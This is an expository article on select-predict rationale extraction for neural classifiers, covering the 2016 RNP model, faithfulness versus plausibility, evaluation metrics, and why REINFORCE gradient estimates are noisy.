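# Select-predict rationale extraction and the difficulty of training its two parts together

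## What a select-predict model is and what it promises

Select-predict rationale extraction is a way of building classifiers that output each decision together with the part of the input that produced it. It uses two neural networks in sequence. The first, the generator, reads the whole input and selects a small part of it, such as a phrase from a review or a few patches of an image. The second, the predictor, receives only that part and outputs the label. The selected part is called the rationale, and users read it as the explanation of the decision. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) proposed the design for text. Later papers call it RNP, and most of them compare their own models with it. Some papers call the generator a selector or extractor, and the 2016 paper calls the predictor an encoder.

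Select-predict models address a problem with the more common way of explaining neural networks, which is to train a classifier first and apply a separate explanation tool afterwards. LIME repeatedly alters the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP also alters the input, and assigns each feature a share of the prediction. Gradient scores measure how much a small change in each feature would shift the output. Dai and Goebel (2026) object in *Learn from A Rationalist* that none of these tools ensures that the features it names were the ones that mattered to the prediction. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) cite two supporting evaluations in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. Adebayo and colleagues found that many such methods produce reasonable-looking explanations even for random networks, which have learned nothing. Zhou and colleagues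 found that many methods miss features that the model demonstrably uses.

Attention weights, the learned weights with which a network averages over the words of a text, are part of the model itself, but they don't reliably show which words it relied on. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. In a modern language model, the vector at each word position may already carry information from every other word in the text. A large weight at the position of "color" therefore reflects an unknown mixture of words, and a heatmap that highlights "color" is misleading.

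A select-predict model avoids the difficulty by removing text before it makes a prediction. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its look and four for its smell. For the look rating, the generator should mark the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The model blanks out the rest, including the remarks on caramel and on whether the beer is true to its style, and the predictor must predict five stars from the phrase alone.

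Let the input be a list of features X = (X₁, …, X_T), one for each word. The generator produces a mask M of T zeros and ones, and the rationale is the product M ∘ X = (M₁X₁, …, M_TX_T). Where the mask is zero, a vector of zeros replaces the word. The predictor f computes the label as f(M ∘ X). The generator usually outputs a probability for each word, and the mask is sampled from these probabilities during training.

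The generator must be kept from selecting the whole text, so the 2016 paper specifies that rationales should be short, form coherent phrases, and suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. Phrases are preferable to scattered words partly because a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give the example of "good", which indicates the opposite sentiment after "not". Even when there is no "not", the rationale has to include the neighbouring words to show that.

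### What the guarantee covers

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the information the model actually used, and plausible if it convinces people, which in practice usually means that it agrees with what they would have marked themselves. An explanation can have one property without the other. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that learns from human-written explanations to write its own. Its explanations may persuade a reader even though nothing ties them to the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

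Select-predict models are meant to be faithful in the limited sense that features outside the rationale contribute nothing to the prediction. Yu and colleagues call this property "certification of exclusion" in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021). If the mask is held fixed, replacing the unselected words cannot change the output of the predictor f, however complicated f is, because f never receives those words. This guarantee depends on where the mask is applied. Dai and Goebel apply it to the raw word or patch vectors, before any layer of the predictor has mixed them. If the mask were applied after the mixing, the selected vectors would already contain information from unselected words, which is also why attention weights mislead.

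*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes practical uses of this guarantee. Someone disputing a decision can object that the model ignored a relevant passage, or that the passage it used does not support the decision. A developer can separate errors where the model selected the wrong text from errors where it selected the right text but made the wrong prediction. A user who does not know the correct answer can trust the model less when the rationale consists of punctuation and stop words.

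The guarantee does not cover why the generator selected the words it did. The generator reads the whole input, so changing an unselected word can change the mask and, through it, the label. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented film review whose writer finds a film about Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose the training data link "Iran" strongly with negative reviews. The generator could predict a negative label because of "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would then flip the label, although the predictor never received "Iran". In effect, the model predicts, selects and predicts again, with the first prediction hidden. Certification of exclusion still holds, but a user who took the rationale for the cause of the decision would be wrong.

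Zheng and colleagues extend the same criticism to the whole design, arguing that if nobody can say why the generator picked a phrase, accepting that phrase is little different from accepting the output of an ordinary black box. They tested how well people can follow the selection, using two models trained on single sentences from film reviews. They replaced one noun, verb or adjective in a sentence with a near-synonym and kept the cases in which the predicted label stayed the same. Raters judged that 91 of 100 replacements preserved the sentiment. Even so, the selection changed in about a third of cases for one model and just under a quarter for the other. In the less stable model, which was also the more accurate, over 70 percent of the changes fell on words other than the replaced one. Graduate students with a background in machine learning then tried to match selections to the original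 and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what guessing would give.

The user study is small. An unstable selection shows that the generator's behaviour is hard to anticipate, but not that any particular rationale misreports what the predictor used. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when they describe generators as black boxes. The promise is best read as covering only the predictor, not how the generator selects the rationale.

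### How researchers score rationales

The most common measure compares the words the model selected with the words people marked. Precision is the share of selected words that people also marked, recall is the share of marked words that the model selected, and rationale F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If annotators marked ten words and the model selected eight, including six of the marked words, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, adds a looser measure that counts a predicted span as correct if its overlap with a human span exceeds half of their union.

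All of this measures plausibility, which Dai and Goebel argue is the wrong target. Suppose a biased set of radiology reports has taught a model to predict cancer from the name of the hospital. A rationale consisting of the hospital's name wouldn't match anything a doctor marked, but it would accurately show what the model relied on, so the reader would know not to trust the prediction. Dai and Goebel prefer to measure task accuracy while fixing the share of the input that the model may select, because accuracy generally rises with the length of the rationale.

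Measuring accuracy at a fixed length also shows that select-predict models commonly do worse than models that read the full text. In a comparison that Jacovi and Goldberg compiled, partly from earlier papers, the 2016 model's error was 7 percent higher than a full-text model's on one short-sentence sentiment task and 160 percent higher on long film reviews. But accuracy doesn't reveal whether the generator is working out the label itself and passing it to the predictor, since a model that does this will score very well. Label scores and rationale scores also don't rise and fall together. In the tests of DeYoung and colleagues, one version of the 2016 model reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.92 on the sentiment of film reviews, while its rationale F1 was 0.32.

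Two further measures aim at faithfulness directly, and both compare probabilities. Write m(x) for the probability that a model assigns to its predicted class on the full input x, and r for the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues define

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.40 on the review without the rationale, then sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.50. Lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better. The two words are also used more loosely to describe aims for the generator. In this sense, a sufficient rationale contains enough to predict the label, and a comprehensive one leaves nothing behind from which the label could be inferred.

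The benchmark uses these two scores for tools that rank words by importance. It does not report them for select-predict models, and the reason given is that such models are faithful by construction as long as the generator and predictor are independent. The omission may not matter much, because the scores are easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an added procedure designed to raise them. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the procedure raised comprehensiveness from 0.05 to 0.65 for words ranked at random, while task performance stayed at 58.2.

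### The two datasets behind most of the experiments

BeerAdvocate is a collection of about 1.5 million beer reviews averaging 145 words. Reviewers give zero to five stars for appearance, smell, palate, taste and the beer overall. For 994 of the reviews, annotators labelled each sentence with the aspect or aspects it discusses. A model trained to predict the smell rating should select words from sentences about smell. Lei and colleagues measured precision as the share of selected words that came from sentences about the relevant aspect, and reported it with the percentage of words selected.

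The dataset is a harder test than it looks because ratings of different aspects are correlated, at 63.5 percent on average and 79.1 percent for the most closely related pair. A model can therefore predict the smell rating fairly well from a sentence about taste, and the mistake is visible only when the selected text is compared with the annotations. However, the annotations record what a sentence is about rather than which words justify the number of stars, so high precision shows only that the model found the right topic.

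The movie reviews in ERASER are fewer and longer: 1,600 for training, 200 for development and 200 for testing, with an average of 774 tokens (words or punctuation marks). Each review is labeled positive or negative, and annotators marked phrases that support the label. The original marks did not cover all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive marks for part of the data. On 96 documents with two annotators each, individual annotators agreed with the majority at an F1 of about 0.80, which is a useful comparison for a model's score.

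Jain and colleagues report that these marks cover 31 percent of a review, and Yu and colleagues observe that they often include several phrases that would each be enough to reveal the label. A generator trained to find a short, sufficient rationale isn't rewarded for selecting all of them. If it may select only 20 percent of a review, its recall against marks covering 31 percent can reach about two thirds at most. Rationale F1 on this dataset is therefore low partly because the marks include more evidence than the generator is trained to select.

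### The circular dependence

Nearly all of this work uses the human marks only for evaluation, so the model trains on inputs and labels with no indication of which words matter. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which the predictor learns to output the correct label from a sampled rationale and the generator learns to produce rationales that help the predictor do so.

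The generator and the predictor each depend on the other to learn. The generator can learn that the colour phrase is a good choice for the look rating only if the predictor already does better with that phrase than with a different one. The predictor can learn what colour words imply about the rating only if the generator already passes them on. Neither condition holds at the start, when the generator selects fragments more or less at random and the resulting error does little to show whether the fragment was uninformative or the predictor used it badly. *FR* (Liu et al., 2022) attributes the difficulty to the generator having the text without the label, while the predictor has the label without the full text. The model can't try every selection either, since a 145-word review allows 2¹⁴⁵ masks, or about 4 × 10⁴³.

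Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem and compare it to discovering the law of gravitation. Nobody can write the formula without knowing that mass and distance are the relevant quantities, and it is hard to identify them without a formula to test them in.

Training the two parts together under these conditions creates three difficulties. First, each word is either selected or not, so the original training rule had to estimate the generator's gradient from randomly sampled masks, and these estimates are very noisy. Second, a predictor that has adapted to poor selections performs best on those same selections, so each part reinforces the other's errors. Third, a generator with access to the whole text can infer the label and encode it in which words it selects, regardless of what those words mean.

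## The first jointly trained generator and predictor (2016)

Lei and colleagues presented their model in November 2016 at a language processing conference in Austin, Texas. The model learned to select text using only reviews and their star ratings as training data. Its two networks trained together to minimize a single loss.

### The two networks

The generator tags each word of a review with a one or a zero. It uses two recurrent networks that read the review one word at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read. One reads from left to right and the other from right to left. At each word, the generator combines the two summaries and converts them into a probability of selecting that word, so the probability depends on the whole review.

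In the simpler version, the independent generator, each word's tag is drawn separately. The probability of a mask is then the product of the probabilities of its tags:

p(M | X) = p(M₁ | X) · p(M₂ | X) · … · p(M_T | X)

Lei and colleagues found this often sufficient, but it can't coordinate its choices. Suppose "ruby" and "red" each have a probability of 0.5. Half of all sampled masks will then contain exactly one of the two words, although the phrase is useful only as a whole. The recurrent generator makes each choice depend on the earlier ones:

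p(M | X) = ∏ₜ p(Mₜ | X, M₁, …, Mₜ₋₁)

An extra recurrent layer keeps track of the tags chosen so far. This version can select "ruby red" half the time and neither word the other half. It can also learn not to select a word it has already selected elsewhere in the review.

The predictor is another recurrent network that reads only the selected words and converts its final summary into a rating. Lei and colleagues rescaled the star ratings to between 0 and 1, so one star is 0.2.

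All these networks use a recurrent unit that the group had developed earlier. In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, Lei (2017) explains that the unit picks up pairs of words even when other words separate them, as in "not nearly as good". The networks are small by current standards. Each version of the generator has between 320,000 and 360,000 parameters.

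### The cost of a selection

For a review X with rating y, the cost of a mask M is

cost(M) = (f(M ∘ X) − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ Mₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error of the predicted rating, which is low only if the selected words are enough to predict from. Without the other two terms, the generator could select the whole review.

The λ₁ term adds a fixed penalty for every selected word, and the λ₂ term adds a penalty for every switch between selected and unselected words. An unbroken phrase in the middle of a review has two switches, one at each end, however long it is, while ten scattered words have twenty.

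In the beer experiments, λ₁ was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂ was twice λ₁. At λ₁ = 0.0003, selecting a ten-word phrase adds 0.0042 to the loss, selecting ten scattered words adds 0.015, and a prediction that is wrong by half a star adds 0.01. Extending a phrase by one word adds 0.0003, while selecting an isolated word adds 0.0015, so an isolated word has to reduce the squared error five times as much to be worth selecting.

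The loss function doesn't set the length of the rationale, so researchers choose λ₁, train the model, see how much text it selects, and try another value if the rationales are too long or too short.

### Estimating the generator's gradient

Training aims to lower the average cost of the masks that the generator samples. For one review, this expected cost is

E[cost] = Σ_M p(M | X) · cost(M)

where the sum runs over all possible masks. With 2ᵀ masks for a text of T words, the predictor would have to read even a 20-word sentence more than a million times. Lei and colleagues mention that stricter assumptions about the networks might make the sum manageable, but they assume only that masks are easy to sample.

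Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, doesn't solve the problem either. It calculates how a small change in each weight would change the cost. A small change in the generator's weights might raise a word's probability from 0.50 to 0.51, but a given sampled mask still either includes the word or leaves it out, so the mask's cost doesn't change.

The solution is to work with the probabilities of the masks. Write θ_g for the generator's weights and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them. Once a mask is fixed, its cost doesn't depend on θ_g, because the generator affects only how likely the mask is. The gradient of the expected cost is therefore

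∇E[cost] = Σ_M cost(M) · ∇p(M | X)

This sum still runs over every mask. Sampling could estimate it if each term were weighted by the probability of its mask, since the sum would then be an average. The log-derivative identity supplies that weight. The derivative of log p is ∇p / p, so

∇p(M | X) = p(M | X) · ∇log p(M | X)

Substituting this into the sum gives

∇E[cost] = Σ_M p(M | X) · cost(M) · ∇log p(M | X) = E[cost(M) · ∇log p(M | X)]

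The generator can now sample N masks, M⁽¹⁾ to M⁽ᴺ⁾, and average over them:

∇E[cost] ≈ (1/N) Σₙ cost(M⁽ⁿ⁾) · ∇log p(M⁽ⁿ⁾ | X)

Training moves each weight against this gradient, which lowers the probability of a high-loss mask more than that of a low-loss one. The two penalties affect the generator in the same way as the prediction error, through the loss assigned to each sampled mask as a whole.

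This is a form of REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. In the slides for his thesis defence, *Interpretable Neural Models for NLP* (2017), Lei treats the review as the situation, the generator as the policy for acting in it, the tags as the actions, and the cost as the reward.

The predictor's gradient needs no such rearrangement. Its weights, θ_f, have no influence on which masks the generator samples, and they don't appear in the penalties. The gradient is

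∇E[cost] = E[∇(f(M ∘ X) − y)²]

with ∇ now taken with respect to θ_f. For each sampled mask, backpropagation calculates the term inside the brackets exactly, and shows how every weight contributed to the error. The generator gets only one number for the entire mask, with no indication of which words were responsible, and its gradient is much noisier as a result.

### One training step

An invented six-word review, "pours a gorgeous amber, smells faint", gives five stars for look, so y = 1. The independent generator starts with a probability of 0.5 for every word, which makes all 64 masks equally likely. In this example, λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02, far higher than in the beer experiments, to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

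The generator samples two masks. One selects "gorgeous amber", and the untrained predictor outputs 0.7. The squared error is 0.09, the penalty for the two words is 0.02 and the penalty for the two switches is 0.04, for a total of 0.15. The other mask selects "a" and "smells", and the predictor outputs 0.5. The squared error is 0.25, the penalty for the two words is 0.02 and the penalty for the four switches is 0.08, for a total of 0.35.

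Each word's probability comes from a score that the generator computes for it, and the gradient of log p(M | X) with respect to that score is Mₜ − pₜ. Here that is 0.5 for a selected word and −0.5 for an unselected one. The estimated gradient for "gorgeous" is

(0.15 × 0.5 + 0.35 × (−0.5)) / 2 = −0.05

and the result for "amber" is the same. Training moves against the gradient, so both scores rise. For "a" and "smells" the gradient is +0.05, and their scores fall. These changes are all in the right direction.

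For "pours" and "faint", however, the gradient is −0.125, so their scores rise the most, although neither word was in either mask. The cost is always positive, which means that the update makes every sampled mask less likely, including its decision to leave those two words out. Over all 64 masks this effect cancels. The average gradient for a word's score is

pₜ(1 − pₜ) · (E[cost | word t selected] − E[cost | word t not selected])

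so in the long run a word gains only if selecting it lowers the expected cost. A step based on two masks can easily go the wrong way.

Meanwhile, the predictor adjusts its weights to move its output towards 1 for both selections. It usefully learns to associate "gorgeous amber" with five stars, but it also learns to associate "a" and "smells" with five stars, and that adjustment is stronger because the error was larger. Training on other reviews that contain the same two words but have lower ratings will reverse this, provided that the generator keeps sampling varied masks.

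### Results on beer reviews

Lei and colleagues first tested how well a predictor could do with the full text. Their recurrent network, trained on 260,000 reviews, had a mean squared error of 0.0087 on the rescaled ratings, which means it was typically off by just under half a star. A support vector machine (SVM), here a linear model that uses single words and pairs of words, had an error of 0.0154 when trained on the same amount of data and 0.0100 when trained on all 1.58 million reviews. The joint model was nearly as accurate as the full-text network while selecting only a small part of each review.

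The 2016 model did less well in a later test. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) trained it to classify beer reviews from 10 percent of their words, and it reached 82.05 percent accuracy, compared with 87.59 percent using the full text.

To test the rationales, Lei and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three aspects and checked the selected words against the 994 reviews whose sentences annotators had labelled by aspect. They didn't use these labels for training or to decide when to stop training. For comparison, they took the words and word pairs with the highest weights in the SVM, and the words with the highest attention weights in an attention model. The table gives the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect.

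| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Independent generator | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Recurrent generator | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All four methods selected about 7 percent of the words for smell and for palate, or roughly ten words in an average review. For appearance, the recurrent generator selected 14 percent and the other three methods selected 13 percent. The recurrent generator's precision on smell means that about one in twenty of the words it selected came from the wrong sentence.

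The advantage over attention doesn't depend on the chosen length. Lei's thesis reports precision for appearance at other lengths, and its figure for attention at 13 percent is slightly lower (77.1). The attention model's precision was 89.1 even when it selected only 1 percent of the words, below the independent generator's 94.9 at 13 percent. Precision fell for every method as it selected more text, and the recurrent generator dropped to 91.2 at 16 percent.

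The recurrent generator was only 0.9 to 1.5 points more precise than the independent one, and its main advantage was that it learned faster. On the smell aspect, both versions selected poorly in the first few passes through the data and then improved sharply. In this experiment, at least, the generator and predictor got past the stage at which neither provided much useful training signal to the other.

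The choice of training data made this easier. Lei and colleagues expected the correlation between aspect ratings to confuse the model, so for each aspect they fitted a linear regression that predicted its rating from the other four. They selected the reviews with the largest prediction errors, such as those of a beer that looks good but tastes bad, and stopped adding reviews when the correlation began to rise steeply. This left between 80,000 and 90,000 reviews per aspect, a little over 5 percent of the dataset. They dropped taste because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 50 percent.

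In the reviews that remained, a sentence about taste is poor evidence for the look rating, so a generator that selects it incurs a high loss. The filtering therefore removed one source of wrong selections before training began. The 2016 results don't show how the model performs without the filtering, and the model did badly when *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* tested it on deliberately biased beer data.

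### Finding similar questions

The second experiment used AskUbuntu, a forum for technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. The task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one. The predictor produced a vector for each question instead of a rating, and training brought the vectors of similar questions closer together than those of random pairs. The training data contained 167,000 questions and 16,000 pairs that users had marked as similar.

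For evaluation, the model ranked 20 candidates for each of 400 questions. Lei and colleagues scored the rankings by mean average precision (MAP), which is high when the similar questions are near the top of the list. Nobody had marked rationales in these questions, so they judged the selected text by how well it worked for retrieval. They expected titles to be the upper limit on performance, because a title is already a short summary written by the person asking.

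On the test questions, titles alone scored a MAP of 60.0 and bodies alone scored 53.0. The recurrent generator scored 54.6 when it selected 11.6 percent of the words and 55.6 when it selected 32.8 percent. The independent generator scored 53.6 with 9.7 percent and 52.6 with 19.7 percent. Lei and colleagues describe their best result, 56.5, as close to that of the titles, but this figure comes from the development questions, which they used to choose among models and on which the titles also scored 56.5. On the test questions, the best model scored 4.4 points below the titles.

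This result is weaker than the one on beer reviews. The generator could select from the titles, which made up about 10 percent of the text. Always selecting the title would have beaten every version of the model. The generator did find useful material outside the titles, such as error messages, which identify a problem well but rarely appear in titles.

The scores also varied widely between training runs. Lei's thesis contains test results for about 40 runs with different penalties and other settings, and only about a quarter of them scored higher than the question bodies. Three runs of the independent generator that selected between 13 and 14 percent of the words scored 54.2, 50.2 and 48.2. The settings differed, so chance doesn't explain all of the spread, but similar amounts of selected text clearly differed greatly in value.

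### How the result was received

The beer result attracted attention mainly because the model needed no human rationales. MIT News' *Making computers explain themselves* (2016) quotes Byron Wallace, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who was presenting a related model at the same conference. His model learned from sentences that people had marked as reasons for a label. He thought the MIT model was better and called its ability to do without such marks "a very nice property".

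The model's inventors mainly had medicine in mind. Lei told MIT News that doctors distrust machine learning largely because it gives them no evidence. The group had already applied the model to pathology reports on breast biopsies, which often run to more than a thousand words. Lei's slides list F-scores of 98 for detecting invasive ductal carcinoma, 97 for lobular carcinoma in situ and 84 for invasion of the lymphatic or blood vessels. The slides include examples of the extracted text but no score for it, so they are evidence that the model could classify the reports, but not that it selected the right passages.

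Within two years, a group that included Barzilay was using the model's rationales in place of human ones. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) taught a system how marked words relate to useful attention weights. This required rationales for 30,000 to 43,000 beer reviews per aspect, far more than people could reasonably mark, so they generated them with the 2016 method. They then applied what the system had learned to hotel reviews, with 200 human-marked examples for each aspect, and reduced errors by more than 15 percent on average compared with the best alternative. The generated rationales were evidently good enough to learn from, although the experiment didn't test whether each one was correct.

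People generally concluded that training a generator and a predictor together under a suitable objective would produce good rationales from labels alone. Lei reached much the same conclusion in his thesis. He also wrote that, because learning depended on sampling rationales, it would be necessary to explore ways to reduce gradient variance and make training more stable.

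## Why the sampled gradient is noisy

The gradient estimate that trains the generator in the 2016 model is correct on average, but it is mostly noise when computed from only a few sampled masks. In *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) trace the estimator back to the 1960s. They call it the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE (Williams, 1992), and say it needs some form of variance reduction to perform competitively.

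### The spread of a single estimate

For an independent generator, one mask gives this estimate of the gradient for the score of word t, which has probability pₜ:

gₜ = cost(M) · (Mₜ − pₜ)

Its average, as in the previous section, is

E[gₜ] = pₜ(1 − pₜ) · dₜ

where dₜ is the change in expected cost when the generator selects the word. This average is the signal that training needs. The variance of a single estimate around it is

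Var[gₜ] = E[cost(M)² · (Mₜ − pₜ)²] − E[gₜ]²

The signal depends only on how much selecting word t changes the cost, while the variance depends on the square of the whole cost. That cost includes a general level that hardly changes from mask to mask, and the effects of every other selected word. Both average out over many samples, but in a single sample they can be far larger than the signal. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate this with a cost that is always 100. The true gradient is zero because the cost is the same for every sample, but the individual estimates still vary.

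### A worked example with 100 words

This example is an original calculation, not a published result. A text has 100 words, and the generator selects each one independently with probability 0.5. Selecting a word raises or lowers the loss by 0.02, regardless of which other words are selected, and the average loss is 1. The size of the signal for one word is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005.

Since Mₜ − pₜ is always either 0.5 or −0.5, its square is always 0.25. The average squared cost is 1² + Var[cost]. Each word's random selection adds 0.25 × 0.02² = 0.0001 to the variance of the cost, so 100 words add 0.01. This gives

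Var[gₜ] = 0.25 × 1.01 − 0.005² = 0.252475

The standard deviation is about 0.5, or a hundred times the signal. Averaging over N masks divides the variance by N, so the noise in the average equals the signal when

N = 0.252475 / 0.005² = 10,099

Even with that many masks, the average has the wrong sign about one time in six.

If we subtract a baseline of 1 from every cost before multiplying, the average of (cost − 1)² is only 0.01, so the variance falls to 0.25 × 0.01 − 0.005² = 0.002475, and N falls to 99.

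The same algebra works for any number of words T, average cost μ, baseline b and effect size d. The average of (cost − b)² is (μ − b)² + Td²/4. Multiplying by 1/4, subtracting the squared signal d²/16 and dividing by it gives

N = 4(μ − b)² / d² + T − 1

The first term disappears when the baseline equals the average cost. The second doesn't depend on the baseline, so longer texts add noise whatever the baseline. For a 145-word beer review N is 144, and for a 774-token film review it is 773. With the best constant baseline, N is still T − 1, where T is the text's length, if all words share a probability other than 0.5 and have the same effect.

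Without a baseline, text length can matter much more. Suppose each selected word adds d = 0.02 to the cost and nothing else does. The average cost is then Td/2, and N becomes T² + T − 1. Doubling the text from 100 to 200 words raises N from 10,099 to 40,199, compared with a rise from 99 to 199 with the baseline. Mohamed and colleagues give the same quadratic growth for a cost that is the sum of many terms.

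Words with larger effects are easier to learn about. At a probability of 0.5 and with the best baseline, N for a word is the sum of the other words' squared effects divided by its own squared effect. If one word changes the cost by 0.2 and the other 99 each change it by 0.02, N is about 1 for the strong word and 198 for each of the others, because the random selection of the strong word adds noise to their estimates.

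In this example, the average cost is 50 times larger than one word's effect, and the ratio can be higher. With the 2016 penalties for beer reviews (λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006), a generator that selects each of 145 words with probability 0.5 has an average cost of about 0.065 from the penalties alone. Selecting a word that is irrelevant to the rating adds 0.0003 on average, less than 1/200 of that.

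The generator doesn't need to sample thousands of masks before each update, because training takes many small steps and errors in different directions partly cancel across steps and reviews. But noisier estimates require smaller steps, so training takes longer. *Hide&Seek* mentions slow training as a possible result of being unable to differentiate through the selection.

### One cost for every word

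The 100 estimates in the example all use the same cost. If a mask has a cost of 0.9 when the average is 1, every selected word gets credit for the improvement, including words that made the prediction worse. Only comparisons across many masks can separate the helpful words from the harmful ones. Mohamed and colleagues recommend first removing any part of the cost that the parameter can't influence, and then doing the multiplication.

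The exact gradient of the expected prediction error is difficult to calculate because the predictor combines words, so the value of selecting "good" depends on whether "not" is also in the mask. The two penalties are easy to handle, at least when the generator selects each word independently. The expected number of selected words is the sum of the selection probabilities, and the expected number of switches also has a simple formula, so ordinary backpropagation could calculate the gradient of both penalties exactly. Lei and colleagues instead included the penalties in the sampled cost, reasoning that a rationale is easier to assess after the generator has produced it.

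The predictor also changes throughout training, so the cost of a given mask changes with it. In the six-word beer review from the previous section, the mask "gorgeous amber" costs 0.15 when the predictor outputs 0.7, but 0.07 once the predictor has learned to output 0.9 for those two words. Old and new costs can't simply be pooled into one large sample, because the old ones were computed with an earlier predictor. The amount of noise changes too. Mohamed and colleagues show that the variance of an estimator can rise or fall sharply with the shape of the cost function, and point out that such changes will occur during training when the cost function is learned.

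### More samples and baselines

Sampling more masks reduces every kind of sampling noise, but slowly. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many masks, and the predictor has to process each one. Lei and colleagues propose averaging over "a few rationales", far fewer than either 99 or 10,099.

A baseline costs almost nothing. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because Mₜ − pₜ averages to zero, so any constant multiplied by it also averages to zero. The formula that Lei and colleagues derived has no baseline, which is why the scores of "pours" and "faint" rose in the six-word review although neither mask included them. With a baseline of 0.25, the two costs of 0.15 and 0.35 become −0.10 and +0.10. The gradient for "pours" and "faint" is then

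(−0.10 × (−0.5) + 0.10 × (−0.5)) / 2 = 0

The baseline removes exactly the unfounded part of the update and leaves the gradients for the words that did appear at −0.05 for "gorgeous" and "amber" and +0.05 for "a" and "smells".

*PACER* (2026), a paper on learning causal graphs, points out that the baseline must not depend on the mask it is applied to. Using the average cost of the current masks breaks this rule, because each mask contributes to its own baseline. With two masks, this halves the expected gradient. Using each mask's cost as the baseline for the other avoids the problem.

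A constant baseline works less well when reviews differ in difficulty. If the average cost of a review is 1.2 and the baseline is 1, the formula gives 4 × 0.2² / 0.02² + 99 = 499 masks instead of 99. The same happens when the predictor improves and the baseline is out of date by 0.2. A learned baseline addresses both problems by estimating the expected cost for each input. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, recommends training a second network for this, called a value network, with a mean squared error loss. This network has to be updated as the predictor changes, and it can't reduce N below T − 1, because it gives the same number for every mask of a review.

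### Control variates

Going below T − 1 requires a correction that takes the rest of the mask into account, which a control variate can provide. A control variate is a quantity that rises and falls with the cost, and its contribution to the gradient is known or can be estimated separately. Training subtracts it from the cost and adds its expected contribution back to the gradient, so the average gradient doesn't change. A baseline is the simplest control variate, with an expected contribution of zero.

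When words are selected independently, the correction for word t can depend on the mask values of all the other words, but not on Mₜ. In the 100-word example, a correction based on the effects of the other 99 words would remove all the remaining noise. But the generator has to learn those effects, so no such correction is available at the start of training.

Running the predictor with and without a word, while keeping the rest of the mask fixed, also measures the word's effect directly. Mohamed and colleagues note that, for a single on-off choice, the gradient with respect to its probability is the cost with the choice on minus the cost with it off. In the worked example, this difference is exactly 0.02. In real text it still varies, because a word's effect depends on what else is in the mask. The main obstacle is that every word needs two runs, so a single mask of a 774-token film review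 would take 1,548.

REBAR reduces the noise with less computation. It still samples masks of zeros and ones, but calculates a control variate from softened masks, whose values lie between zero and one. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses it to train a generator. REBAR removes more noise the more similarly the predictor behaves on softened and real masks.

### Actor-critic training in INVASE

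*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) describes a select-predict model for many kinds of data. The model combines REINFORCE with a learned baseline and has three networks: a selector, a predictor and a baseline network. The selector corresponds to the generator and draws each feature independently.

They call the training method actor-critic, a reinforcement learning term for methods in which an actor makes choices and a critic evaluates them. *ASAC* (2019), by the same three authors, applies these terms to a related model that decides which medical measurements to take. The selector is the actor because it chooses what to observe, and the predictor is the critic because it returns its prediction errors.

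INVASE's actor and critic are essentially the generator and predictor of 2016. In *Machine Learning*, by contrast, the critic is an extra network that estimates the reward of a particular choice. It helps when the same choice can receive different rewards by chance. A select-predict model has little need for one, because the predictor can calculate the loss for a given mask exactly. INVASE instead reduces the noise with its third network.

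The baseline network reads the complete input and learns to predict the label. In the notation used here, and following the account by Jethani and colleagues, the cost of a mask for an input with label y is

cost(M) = −log f(y | M ∘ X) + log f_full(y | X) + λ Σₜ Mₜ

where f gives the predictor's probability for the correct label and f_full gives the baseline network's. Suppose that a mask reduces the probability of the correct label from 0.9 with the full input to 0.6. On a harder input, another mask reduces it from 0.6 to 0.4. The predictor's own losses are 0.51 and 0.92, which makes the second mask look much worse. After subtraction both are 0.41, since each mask kept two thirds of the probability. The baseline network's loss doesn't depend on the mask, so the expected gradient stays the same.

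Subtracting the baseline removes differences in difficulty between inputs, but the baseline is usually lower than the average objective across masks. It leaves out the length penalty, and a network that receives every feature will usually have a lower loss than a predictor that receives a random half of them. If the baseline is 0.2 too low, the worked example again requires 499 masks. And because the baseline is the same for every mask of an input, subtracting it doesn't remove the noise from the random selection of the other features.

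### Signs of instability in trained models
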